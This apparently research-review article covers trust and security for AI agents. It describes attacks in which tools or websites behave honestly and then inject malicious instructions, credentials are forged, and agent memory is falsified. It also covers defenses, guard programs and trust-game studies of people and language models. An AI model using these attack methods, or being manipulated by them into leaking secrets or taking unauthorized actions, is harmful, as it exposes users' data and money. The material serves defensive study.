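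Reviewing a tool before use can't reveal later changes. A company could approve one exact version and review every update, which would have given it a chance to catch postmark-mcp. Reviewing updates doesn't work for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change the tool without sending an update. A short trial may also end before the tool turns malicious. In one test from *MCPShield* (2026), a weather server switched to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call.

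Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with servers that returned honest results until call number N and manipulated results from then on. On average, the attack succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a manipulated result. A defense that compared later results with earlier ones reduced the success rate to 42.7%.

The researchers attribute the attack's success to the honest phase, but report no comparison with a server that lies from the start. They call varying N "a natural next experiment". Some attacks probably needed no trust. One variant, in which the server stopped supplying data, succeeded at least 94% of the time on every model because the agent had no other source. Direct attempts to obtain secrets such as access keys succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time, even after the honest phase.

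### Detecting a change of behavior

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a guard program can stop a harmful call after a tool has passed a few trials. In each of 1,970 recorded episodes, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool behaves plausibly during the trials and causes harm only if the final call uses a particular combination of settings. Safe episodes with the same kind of task and tool serve as controls.

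Three existing guards accepted every malicious call. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, accepted 22% of them but also rejected 80% of normal calls. The study's own guard, VISTA-Guard, accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones. The comparison favors VISTA-Guard because it was trained on similar episodes, while the existing guards were designed for other attacks.

The researchers combine the two kinds of error in one score:

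G = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R)

A is the percentage of malicious calls accepted, and R is the percentage of normal calls rejected. VISTA-Guard scored 84.2 on familiar kinds of tools and 56.9 on unfamiliar ones. The score fell because VISTA-Guard rejected 25.5% of normal calls to unfamiliar tools, although it accepted a smaller share of malicious calls (2.4%) than it did with familiar ones.

VISTA-Guard relies partly on detecting small faults during the trials. In the study's worked example, two of the three trials produced a warning about inconsistent data. One version of the guard, given only the final call, rejected 89% of normal calls. VISTA-Guard would probably do badly against the long con, because a website whose first five answers are all correct leaves few or no faults to detect.

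Whether a longer history helps the guard also depends on those faults. With one or two trials of a faulty tool, GPT-5.4 accepted every call, malicious or not, but with three it blocked 56% of the malicious ones. More experience with a flawless website helped the attacker instead. Yan and colleagues built their episodes for the test rather than collecting them from tools in use, and they leave open how the guard would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

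### Why a true credential can't give permission

Xu and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't try to detect dishonesty. Their action-authorization separation applies three checks before any action on a company's list of sensitive operations:

- Source: did the action come from the user or a system rule, or has the user explicitly endorsed it?
- Necessity: is there no safe way to reach the goal without it?
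- Authorization: does the company's permission table let the party behind the request perform this operation?

The agent may act only if all three answers are yes, and anything not listed in the table is refused. The researchers compared this defense with prompt-based versions of four others in the same 56 environments.

| Defense | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
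|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Giving outside text lower priority | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Checking credentials against a registry | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| Labeling data by trust (CaMeL) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Separating instructions from facts (StruQ) | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Action-authorization separation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

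The registry check stopped most attacks, but some got past it because a registered identifier doesn't prove permission. Even if the marketplace in the worked example were properly registered and its package were exactly what it published, the company would not have authorized anyone to load that package into its order system. Neither the marketplace nor the registry can grant that permission.

Boots found the same gap when software had authenticated every agent. Showing the model where each report came from raised its rate of unauthorized requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Proof of identity seemed to increase harm in a similar way in TRUSTFORK. When the model instead received verified evidence and instructions to check the limits of its permission, the rate was 15%. A separate program compared every request with the user's actual permission and blocked all the unauthorized ones.

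### What the perfect score leaves open

Every attack in the 56 environments should fail all three of Xu and colleagues' checks, because the request always comes from an outside website, a safe alternative always exists, and the permission table refuses outsiders by default. Any one check, applied correctly, would have been enough to stop an attack, so we can't tell from the results which checks matter. Both models did apply the checks reliably when told to.

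The 100% completion rate was also easier to reach than it sounds, because an agent could finish every task without the harmful action. The study doesn't test how the defense handles a sensitive action that the user wants. As written, the necessity check would refuse a user's own order for a fast payment if a slower, safer method existed. Boots's test was better in this respect because half of its 80 harmless tasks required an action that the user had approved. The model completed all 80 under the checks on evidence and permission.

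Xu and colleagues report testing their defense only against the original attack, not against one adapted to the defense. The defense is a set of instructions in the agent's prompt, so it depends on the model's judgment of where a request came from and whether a safe alternative exists. An attacker who knew this could try to mislead the model on those points. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against two defenses that relied on prompts, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

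Checks written in ordinary program code are harder to get past with persuasive text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to evade it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test was small and used one weak model and one handmade attack, so a stronger attacker might do better.

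A company could enforce its permission table in the same way, since looking up an entry takes no judgment. But the code receives only the agent's command, which makes it hard to determine whether the idea came from the user or a website. A simpler rule would list the operations allowed for each task. An agent connecting the order system could then install the approved connector, but it would need a person's approval to load any other package, however helpful the website had been.

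## Agents set to trust more than people do

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't settle how readily it should rely on others. People trust strangers more than we might expect, and they are poor at recognizing lies. Setting an agent to trust as much as people do is therefore less cautious than it sounds, even though setting it to trust more seems riskier.

### How much people trust strangers

Economists often measure trust with a game for two strangers. Each starts with $10, as Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan explain in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). The sender gives any part of this to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns as much or as little as they like. A sender who gives x dollars and gets back a share r of the tripled sum ends up with

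10 − x + 3rx

Sending money pays only if r is above one third. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a sender who expects this should send nothing. In experiments, people typically send about half of their money.

The amount people send depends on how researchers run the game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined data from 162 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants in total, and found that people sent significantly different amounts depending on whether payment was random and whether the other player was simulated. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 experiments, differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variation in trust. A designer therefore can't use the laboratory figure of half as the human level of trust for buying software or sharing medical files.

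People's behavior also differs from their expectations. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a simpler game in which a participant can keep $5 or pass it to a partner. If the participant passes it, the partner receives $20 and can return $10 or keep everything.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' average estimate of the chance that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
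| Average chance of winning they required to gamble $5 for $10 | 62% | 75% |
| Participants who trusted the partner | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who returned money | 79% | 90% |

Based on participants' own estimates and attitudes to risk, only 30% should have passed on the money. Dunning and colleagues attribute much of the additional trust to a social norm: people think they ought to trust and don't want to insult a partner by doubting the partner's character. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a simultaneous choice, which participants saw more as a gamble, the share willing to take the risk fell from about 60% to about a third.

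"Human-like" trust could therefore mean several things. An agent that copied people's expectations would be warier than one that copied their behavior, and an agent that knew how often partners actually repaid would trust more than either. The politeness behind human trust is also a poor reason for an agent to rely on a seller, since it benefits frauds as much as honest partners. The high repayment rates come from ordinary participants assigned to each other, whereas a purchasing agent may meet sellers who sought it out because it was easy to cheat.

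### How well people recognize lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they believed slightly more than half of the lies.

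If a share b of statements are lies and these rates hold, the chance that a statement is a lie even though the judge believed it is

P = 0.53b / (0.53b + 0.61(1 − b))

When one statement in ten is a lie, the judge's opinion reduces the risk only slightly, from 10% to a P of about 9%. The true rates may differ when lies are rare, because most of these experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines what that even mix implies.

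The reanalysis starts from truth-default theory, which Levine (2014) set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*. Under this theory, people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The presumption is useful because most communication is honest, but it leaves people open to occasional deceit. In Levine's first experiment, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned toward belief.

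These findings concern how people judge what someone says, but a careful buyer can also call the auditing firm and ask about the certificate. People who presume honesty do this only when something seems wrong, and a good forgery gives them no reason to check. An agent that presumed honesty as people do would share this weakness unless its designer made it verify certificates routinely.

### Language models in the same games

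Experiments on older models show how easily instructions change a model's level of trust. Li and colleagues had models from early 2025 or earlier play ten rounds as the sender against a program that always returned the same share. Each round, the prompt reported the average return so far. The scores below are the sender's final money as a share of the maximum possible.

| Model | Told to maximize profit, receiver returns everything | Told to seek risk, receiver returns nothing |
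|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 57% |
| o1-mini | 33% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 40% | 0% |

A sender who keeps all the money in the profitable game ends with $100 of a possible $300, or 33%, so o1-mini evidently sent almost nothing to a perfectly reliable partner. In the other game, o3-mini's score of 0% means it sent its full $10 in all ten rounds to a partner who returned nothing. The two games differed only in the stated objective and the partner. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted better to the partner, though it still lost a good deal of money to the one who returned nothing.

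Other studies found that models' trust was closer to people's. Lerman and Dover, in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), varied the competence, benevolence and integrity of people in scenarios such as a loan application, and the models' trust broadly resembled human trust. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched people in how much money it returned to other players, but this doesn't show how much the model would risk on a stranger. They also warn against treating more trust as better, because safe cooperation depends on how well trust fits the partner.

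Training can also change how much a model trusts by default. *Social Priors* (2026) compares language models trained toward prosocial or antisocial behavior with the original model. With no record of the other player, the prosocial models sent more money than the antisocial ones, and both sent more than the original. The researchers then gave the models records of how the other player had treated earlier participants. When the record showed three exploitative exchanges, both groups sent nothing. When it showed ten, the antisocial models sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30, about half of the $8.60 they sent to a player with ten fair exchanges.

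A longer record of cheating should reduce trust further, so the prosocial models' response is a mistake whatever level of trust their designer wanted. It also suggests that training an agent to be more trusting can weaken its response to evidence against a partner. The problem wouldn't show up in a test with strangers or with partners who have only a short record of cheating.

### Baseline trust and response to evidence

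*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) separated a model's general readiness to trust from its response to evidence. Nineteen models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had to decide whether to entrust tasks to particular agents in three simulated settings. They received feedback in ordinary language on how capable, reliable and willing each agent was. The models also completed a 12-item questionnaire designed for people, with statements such as "It is easy for me to trust others."

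Nearly all the models scored high on the trust questionnaire, but their decisions differed widely. Llama-2-7B scored low but delegated generously in every setting, with little regard for whether the other agent could do the task. Qwen2.5-7B scored high but delegated cautiously. GPT-4o-mini adjusted its decisions to the evidence, and models did this better when they had a memory of earlier results. These are all old models, but the distinction between questionnaire scores and actual decisions applies to newer ones too.

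Responding strongly to evidence about a seller is clearly better when the evidence is honest, but it can make an agent easier to fool when the evidence is forged. Suppose one agent hands work to 60% of sellers whatever their record, while another hands it to 20% of unknown sellers and 90% of those with a good record. The second agent is safer against a cheat with no record, but a cheat with a convincing forged record fools it more often than the first. Plebe's simulations tested how models use evidence about other agents' competence, not whether they notice forged evidence.

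Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in pairs, with the same model on both sides. To build trust, they had the pair exchange a few friendly messages, supplied such an exchange ready-made, or told the model that the two had worked together for a long time. All these methods made the models easier to persuade, even with identical arguments. The trust that models reported had little relation to how they behaved, or a strongly negative one, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires. Since a few friendly messages had an effect, an attacker may not always need to provide real help first, as in the long con.

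A designer who sets trust through wording faces a similar difficulty. In *Nudgeability* (2026), reasoning models could either answer a question themselves or delegate it. Changing the wording from confidence to doubt shifted the delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 tests of open models. Whether a model changed its decision on a question had little to do with whether it could answer that question unaided. If the same holds for trust in a seller, telling an agent to be more trusting would make it rely on more sellers without making it better at choosing them.

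### The Trust Paradox experiment

The most direct test of higher trust is in *The Trust Paradox*, by Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the long con). Its 1,488 exchanges covered 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. In each, one agent held a secret, such as a warehouse password, and its instructions stated how far it trusted the other agent. The researchers assigned this trust a value of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and counted an exchange as overexposure if the holder disclosed more than the task required.

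| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

GPT's rate rose by 29 percentage points from low to middle trust and by only 7 from middle to high, while Llama's rose by 17 points and then 49. If the middle setting were close to human-like trust, a high-trust design would add little risk for GPT and a great deal for Llama. But Xu and colleagues chose the three values themselves and didn't compare any of them with people, so their "default" of 0.5 may not match how much people trust.

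The smaller differences may also be due to chance. If the 1,488 exchanges were spread evenly over the models, the programs used to run them and the trust levels, each percentage in the table would be based on about 83 exchanges, or roughly four per scenario. With samples of that size, chance alone could explain the gap between 34% and 41%. The program also mattered. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of exchanges under one program and 38% under another.

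### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Part of the increase came from the design, because a higher trust value also loosened the holder's checks and let it add more detail. To measure the effect of belief, the researchers would have had to change the description of the partner while keeping the checks the same.

The scoring may count some sensible decisions as failures. Xu and colleagues describe a strict setting in which no sensitive information is necessary, so any disclosure is too much. But in one scenario, the warehouse is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and nobody can enter without the password. The manager would arguably be right to give it to a trusted employee and may also be right to refuse a distrusted one, yet the scoring would still count the difference as added risk from trust.

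The rate of overexposure was lower under overt impersonation (20%) than for emergencies and out-of-scope requests (41%). Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to openly malicious requests being easier to detect, but the scenarios suggest another explanation. In the two with a false order from a superior, the impostor wants the holder to change an access code to one the impostor already knows. A holder who obeyed would give the impostor access without revealing any secret, so a measure of disclosure might miss the breach. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the agents resisted impersonation.

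The claimed benefit of trust has even less support. Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust, giving rates of 5%, 22% and 71% for Llama. These are the same as Llama's overexposure rates, and the chart they cite for task success shows overexposure. The study defines no separate measure of success. Higher trust may well help agents complete tasks, but this experiment provides no evidence of it, so only half of the tradeoff that gives the paradox its name has been tested.

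### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

The study tested two defenses separately on DeepSeek and Llama. One splits each secret among several holders, and the other adds a guardian agent that coaches the holder in confidentiality and checks each reply before it goes out. The guardian can allow the reply, shorten it, refuse it or ask for verification.

| Overexposure | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
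|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defense | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama, no defense | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Both defenses helped Llama only at high trust, while each helped DeepSeek about as much at middle trust as at high trust. Neither defense made high trust as safe as low trust. A highly trusting Llama with a guardian disclosed too much in 36% of exchanges, compared with 5% for a distrustful Llama with no defense. Xu and colleagues recommend combining the two defenses but did not test them together. They also say the defenses barely reduce task success, but they did not measure success separately, which is the same problem as with their claim about trust.

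### Granting access only when every layer passes

Nipu and colleagues replied to the paradox in 2026 with a design in which good behavior in one respect can't make up for failure in another. The controller keeps five trust scores for each partner, covering whether it makes accurate claims, cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and follows institutional rules. The researchers call these layers because the later ones can depend on the earlier ones.

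If trust in a partner's accuracy is T₁, its effective trust in a dependent layer with score T is at most

E = T × (1 − c(1 − T₁))

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly that layer depends on accuracy. A partner with a score of 0.9 for cooperation but 0.2 for accuracy gets an effective score of only 0.18 for cooperation if c is 1, and 0.54 if c is 0.5.

The controller then combines the five effective scores into one:

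Φ = (α₁E₁ᵖ + … + α₅E₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights α add up to 1 and grow for layers that have recently caused harm. Because p is negative, the weakest layer affects the combined score most. With four effective scores of 0.9, one of 0.2 and equal weights, an ordinary average would be 0.76, but with p = −6 the combined score is about 0.26. A partner gets an ability, such as writing to a database, only if Φ reaches the threshold for that ability and every layer it requires reaches its own threshold. It loses the ability as soon as either condition fails.

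Nipu and colleagues prove that a partner whose accuracy collapses will lose high-risk abilities however cooperative it seems. They checked this in a numerical simulation with no language models. For 80 steps, a simulated partner passed about 90% of its checks in every layer. It then passed 30% of its accuracy checks and 93% of its cooperation checks. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the risky ability an average of 3.1 steps after accuracy dropped.

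That speed probably depends on the cutoff being close to an honest partner's usual score. With the study's settings, trust in each layer averages 0.75 before the collapse. Three steps later, trust in accuracy has fallen only to about 0.68, a drop of about 10%, and the combined score can't fall much faster than that. To cross the cutoff of 0.55 so quickly, the combined score must have started at around 0.6. An honest partner would therefore have been close to losing access, and a few unlucky checks might have been enough to cut it off. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest partners lost access this way.

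The proof also assumes that each layer's checks are informative. Requiring all five layers helps against forgery if an attacker has to fake each one separately. If the layers are independent, an attacker with a 50% chance of passing each one would pass all five 3% of the time, and an honest partner with a 95% chance at each would pass all five 77% of the time. But if several layers rely on the same credential, one stolen key could satisfy them all.

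The proof therefore solves a narrower problem than the one Xu and colleagues studied. It covers partners that become unreliable, but a holder can also tell a perfectly reliable partner more than that partner needs to know. Such a partner would pass all five layers. The controller could still limit which files the holder may open, but within those limits the holder could add any details to its answers.

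### What a direct comparison would need

No published experiment appears to compare how a high-trust agent and one calibrated to human trust respond to forged signals. Researchers would first need to give people the same task as the agent, with the same stakes and information, because people's trust depends so much on the situation. For the purchasing agent, they could show buyers the seller's listing and record how much the buyers believe it, how many customer records they would send, and what would make them stop. They could then adjust an agent until its decisions matched the buyers' decisions.

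The agents in the comparison should use the same current model, tools and permissions. One would have the default, human-like level of trust, one would trust everybody more, and one would trust only verified partners more. The comparison should vary how much an agent believes a partner separately from how much it shares, which *The Trust Paradox* did not do. Each agent would meet honest and dishonest sellers, some with no credentials and some with convincing ones. The dishonest sellers' credentials would be forged, stolen or bought.

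Let H₀ and H₁ be a high-trust agent's attack success rates without and with the false signal, and let D₀ and D₁ be the same rates for the human-like agent. The extra vulnerability to forgery is

V = (H₁ − H₀) − (D₁ − D₀)

Suppose the human-like agent falls for 10% of attacks without a forged signal and 30% with one. An agent that trusts everybody more might have rates of 40% and 60%. It is easier to cheat, but the forged signal adds the same 20 percentage points as it does for the human-like agent, so V = 0. An agent that trusts verified partners more might have rates of 10% and 60%. The forged signal then adds 50 percentage points, so V = 30 percentage points. A test that used only forged signals would give both high-trust agents a score of 60% and would not show the difference.

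The researchers would also have to record how many tasks each agent completes and how many honest sellers it turns away, using measures that don't count disclosure as success. Attackers should be free to adapt to each agent, because a forgery designed for the human-like agent might not be the best one against the others. The test would need about 700 independent trials per agent to distinguish an attack success rate of 10% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards. That is more than eight times the roughly 83 trials behind each percentage in *The Trust Paradox*.

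## How much trust is worth extending when signals can be forged

Simple arithmetic can show when relying on a forgeable signal is worthwhile, even without a direct test of high-trust agents against human-like ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on how often attackers manage to present the signal and how much they can take when they do. The seven attacks differ widely in both respects.

| Case | What the attacker faked | Cost to the attacker | What the agent could have checked | Defense that worked |
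|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented awards | Awards, ratings and reviews in a seller's own listing | Nothing | The issuer, though not in the test market | None tested, but the claims had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claimed name | The owner's display name | Nothing | The permanent user ID | Comparing IDs, but only in the old channel |
| Purchased reputation | Client reports | Median of $0.0027 to $0.055 per report | Whether it knew the reviewers | None tested; counting only known reviewers should work |
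| Hardware attestation | A signed report on the running program | Under $1,000, plus access to a server | Who controlled the machine | Revoking the key once Intel knew of it |
| False labels | A subagent's model name, tier or family | Control of one subagent's label or instructions | The work itself | Hiding labels helped most, but did not reliably reduce final harm |
| Forged records | Notes of checks that never ran | Write access to the agent's memory | A log kept outside that memory | A separate ledger stopped every forgery tested |
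| Genuine help | An authority and a rule, after five correct pages | A website with working help for one task | Whether the user had authorized the action | Authorization checks stopped every attack tested |

The two defenses that stopped every attack, Rahman and Kim's ledger and Xu and colleagues' authorization checks, both rely on a record the attacker can't write to.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a share q of the counterparties an agent meets are attackers. An honest counterparty presents a valid signal with probability h, and an attacker manages to present one with probability f, the forgery rate. The agent deals with everyone whose signal passes. Each honest deal earns it G dollars, each attack costs it L dollars, and refusing a deal earns and costs nothing. Accepting the signal then pays if

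(1 − q)hG > qfL

The left side is the average gain from honest counterparties, and the right side is the average loss to attackers. The highest forgery rate that the agent can tolerate is therefore

f = (1 − q)hG / (qL)

With h = 0.95 and G = 1, this gives:

| Share of attackers (q) | Loss per attack (L) | Tolerable forgery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 47% |
| 20% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 20% | 10 | 38% |
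| 2% | 10 | Any |

An agent's own behavior can move it from the first row to the second. If it accepts a signal that 40% of attackers can forge, it makes a small profit while attackers are rare. But an attacker who keeps everything the agent loses makes an average of $40 per attempt, which will attract others. Once attackers make up 20% of counterparties, the agent loses an average of more than $7 for each counterparty it meets.

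Capping the loss at $10 raises the tolerable forgery rate from 3.8% to 38%. It also cuts the attacker's average takings at a 40% forgery rate from $40 to $4, so an attack that costs more than $4 to prepare loses money.

G is easy to overestimate. If the agent can turn to a supplier it already knows, it loses only the amount by which the stranger's offer is better when it refuses the stranger, not the whole value of the deal. If that amount is 10 cents, the 47% in the first row falls to 4.7%.

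The forgery rate is also hard to measure, and for an unfiltered ERC-8004 average an agent should assume that it is close to 100%.

### When another check earns its cost

A second check can catch some of the attackers who pass the first, but it costs something to run and turns away some honest counterparties. Suppose it costs k dollars each time and lowers the forgery rate from f to f′ and the honest pass rate from h to h′. It is worth running if

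qL(f − f′) > (1 − q)G(h − h′) + k[(1 − q)h + qf]

The left side is the fraud the check prevents. The first term on the right is the honest trade lost because of the check, and the second is the cost of running it on everyone who passed the first signal.

Suppose a check costs 5 cents and lowers the share of attackers who pass from 10% to 2%, but also lowers the share of honest partners who pass from 95% to 90%. If 2% of counterparties are attackers and each could cause a $100 loss, the check prevents 16 cents of fraud per counterparty at a total cost of about 10 cents. If the loss is capped at $10, the check prevents only 1.6 cents of fraud and is no longer worthwhile. If the share of attackers rises to 20%, the check becomes worthwhile again, even with the cap.

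If the check itself is free, the rule gives the share of honest counterparties worth refusing to prevent more forgeries. With 2% attackers and a $100 loss, preventing one percentage point of forgeries is worth refusing about two percentage points of honest counterparties. With 20% attackers, it is worth refusing 25 percentage points.

In the long con experiment, Xu and colleagues found that giving outside text lower priority cut the success rate of attacks on ZCode by 50 percentage points but also lowered its task completion rate by about 23 points. If 2% of tasks involved an attack, this defense would benefit a company with $100 at stake in each attack and $1 in each ordinary task. With $10 at stake in each attack, the company would lose more from unfinished work than it saved. The comparison is rough because every task in the experiment included an attack, and the defense might interfere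 less with harmless work.

Companies can easily overlook the cost of caution, because a fraud shows up in the accounts but a good deal that an agent refused does not. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their simulated market by measuring welfare as

W = −(C + D)

where C is the share of buyers who relied on an invented claim and D is the damage to honest sellers. A penalty that stopped every lie by driving honest sellers out of business would therefore score badly.

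Some checks also add a lot of delay for little benefit. In TRUSTFORK, Mao and colleagues found that requiring a check before each action more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode. But the share of tasks in which a check finished before the relevant action rose only from 82.5% to 91.1%, because the orchestrators often checked in time anyway.

### Attackers choose where to strike

The break-even rule treats attackers as evenly spread over all deals. Suppose they are 2% of all counterparties but all target the largest tenth of deals. They then make up 20% of the counterparties in that tenth. If gains and losses grow in proportion to deal size, the tolerable forgery rate there is 3.8%, compared with the 47% calculated from the overall share of attackers. An agent should therefore estimate q separately for its most valuable deals.

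Attackers also choose which signal to forge. If an agent accepts any one of three certificates, and attackers can forge them 1%, 5% and 60% of the time, they can fool the agent at least 60% of the time. Accepting a fourth certificate helps honest newcomers who lack the other three, but it can make the agent easier to attack and never harder.

Forgery rates from published tests can mislead for a similar reason. Karamchandani and colleagues first considered a crude false record that openly told the agent to skip a check, and they expected a simple keyword filter to block it. A test that used only this version would have put the forgery rate near zero, but FARMA always succeeded against the patient-record agent. A rate measured against older attacks is therefore best treated as a lower limit.

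### Many copies fail together

Thousands of companies may run the same agent on the same model, with nearly the same instructions. A forgery that fools one copy will probably fool many others. The break-even rule doesn't account for this because it uses only averages.

Suppose that each of N copies has a probability p of being fooled in a given month, and that r is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. The average number of copies fooled is Np whatever r is, but the variance is

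Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 1,000 copies and p = 1%, an average of ten copies fail each month. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so a month with 30 failures would be extraordinary. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 32. If the copies always fail together, none fail in 99 months out of 100, but all 1,000 lose money in the other month, which would ruin a platform or insurer that had set aside enough for ten losses.

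An attacker who can run a copy of the agent privately can also test forgeries until one works, then use it on all the other copies before their owners notice. A company's human buyers are harder to attack this way, because a trick that fools one may not fool the next.

*Magentic Marketplace* is an extreme case because all the customers' assistants in a run used the same model, so the prompt injections that fooled weak models often diverted every payment. Copies of a model can also share quirks unrelated to trust. When Bansal and colleagues offered three identical businesses, Qwen3-4B picked the third on the list 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, about twice the rate expected by chance. A seller who learned this could exploit every copy by arranging to appear third.

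Using a different model as a checker may help. In TRUSTFORK, Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family and in 3.3% when it came from another. The tasks behind the two figures may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also doesn't measure how often two models fall for the same forgery.

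One advantage of identical copies of an agent is that a repair can reach all of them at once, but the operator needs to hear about the first failure quickly to benefit. A limit on the copies' combined losses would also help, because it could stop an attack before anyone understood how it worked.

### Reputation as something to cash in

The more trust a counterparty has earned, the more an agent can lose to it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that can cheat at any time, take part of the money it holds and start again under a new identity. The seller's business depends on its average score and the length of the record behind that score. A better reputation therefore gives the seller more future income to lose, but also more money to steal.

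To see which effect wins, let θ be the share of its current business that a cheat can take, φ the fee that an honest seller earns on each dollar of business, and β the value today of a dollar earned one period from now. When reputations change slowly and sellers post no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

θ > φ / (1 − β)

The right side is the present value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.06 as their standard case. At β = 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2, so a better reputation makes the seller more reliable. At β = 0.9, they are worth only 0.6, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive.

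The researchers also assume that a new identity starts with 1% of the maximum possible business and that returning to the market costs 5% of that maximum. With β = 0.9, their formula implies that cheating becomes profitable once a seller's business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. Only sellers above that size cheat, so a buyer who prefers the most established seller would choose one that cheats.

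Requiring a deposit that sellers forfeit if they cheat can change this. If sellers must deposit 10% of the value they handle, and tying up that money costs them 3% per period, the threshold in the formula rises to about 150% of the maximum, which no seller can reach. But deposits make honest business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required deposit never makes honest sellers put more effort into quality, and may make them put in less. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, preferably in an asset the seller could not use profitably elsewhere.

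The model also covers a seller who cheats, keeps the old name and takes one bad report. Cheating is generally worthwhile for more sellers in this case than when they have to start again under a new name, because much of a long record survives a single report. A registry whose scores hardly move after a proven fraud can therefore attract cheats even more than one where new identities are easy to get.

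These results come from mathematics and numerical solutions, not from data on real agents. The model assumes that feedback reflects true quality and that a cheat always forfeits the deposit, and it leaves out fake reviews. The simple threshold also becomes less accurate as reputations change faster. Still, the model gives a reason not to raise a seller's limit automatically as its score rises.

### Limiting losses to all false identities together

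Limiting how much buyers can lose to each seller doesn't help much if one attacker can pose as a hundred sellers and take $10 through each. *AgentValve* describes a payment system that limits what honest buyers can lose to all of an attacker's identities combined.

Each agent trusts particular other agents up to a certain amount of money. A payment can go ahead only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity to cover it. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees it and adds direct trust equal to the payment, while a bad report uses it up permanently. If the buyer doesn't report before a deadline, the system frees the capacity without adding trust.

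Let C be the total trust that honest agents extend directly to dishonest ones. Every payment from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to use some of it, so the honest agents' exposure E at any moment satisfies

E ≤ C

If two honest agents each extend $10 to an attacker, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk. Creating thousands of accounts that all claim to trust each other doesn't raise this limit.

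The researchers confirmed this with up to 10,000 false identities in a network based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026. Exposure stayed the same however many they added. It grew 10,000-fold under two rival rules, one based on the number of good reviews and the other on the reported value of deals. They had set both rules to grow in proportion to the number of identities, so the contrast illustrates the theory rather than testing it independently.

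The guarantee assumes that the blockchain is secure and that the agents who supply the network's initial trust are honest. New sellers can get trust from these agents by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust they receive, so an attacker would have to pay $50 to get $50 of exposure.

The limit caps potential losses at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. Good reports raise the limit, so a patient cheat could do ten honest $10 jobs for a buyer and gain another $100 of trust to exploit. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system frees that part of the limit and the attacker can use it again. The design protects well against mass-produced identities but much less against an attacker who takes time to build trust before cheating.

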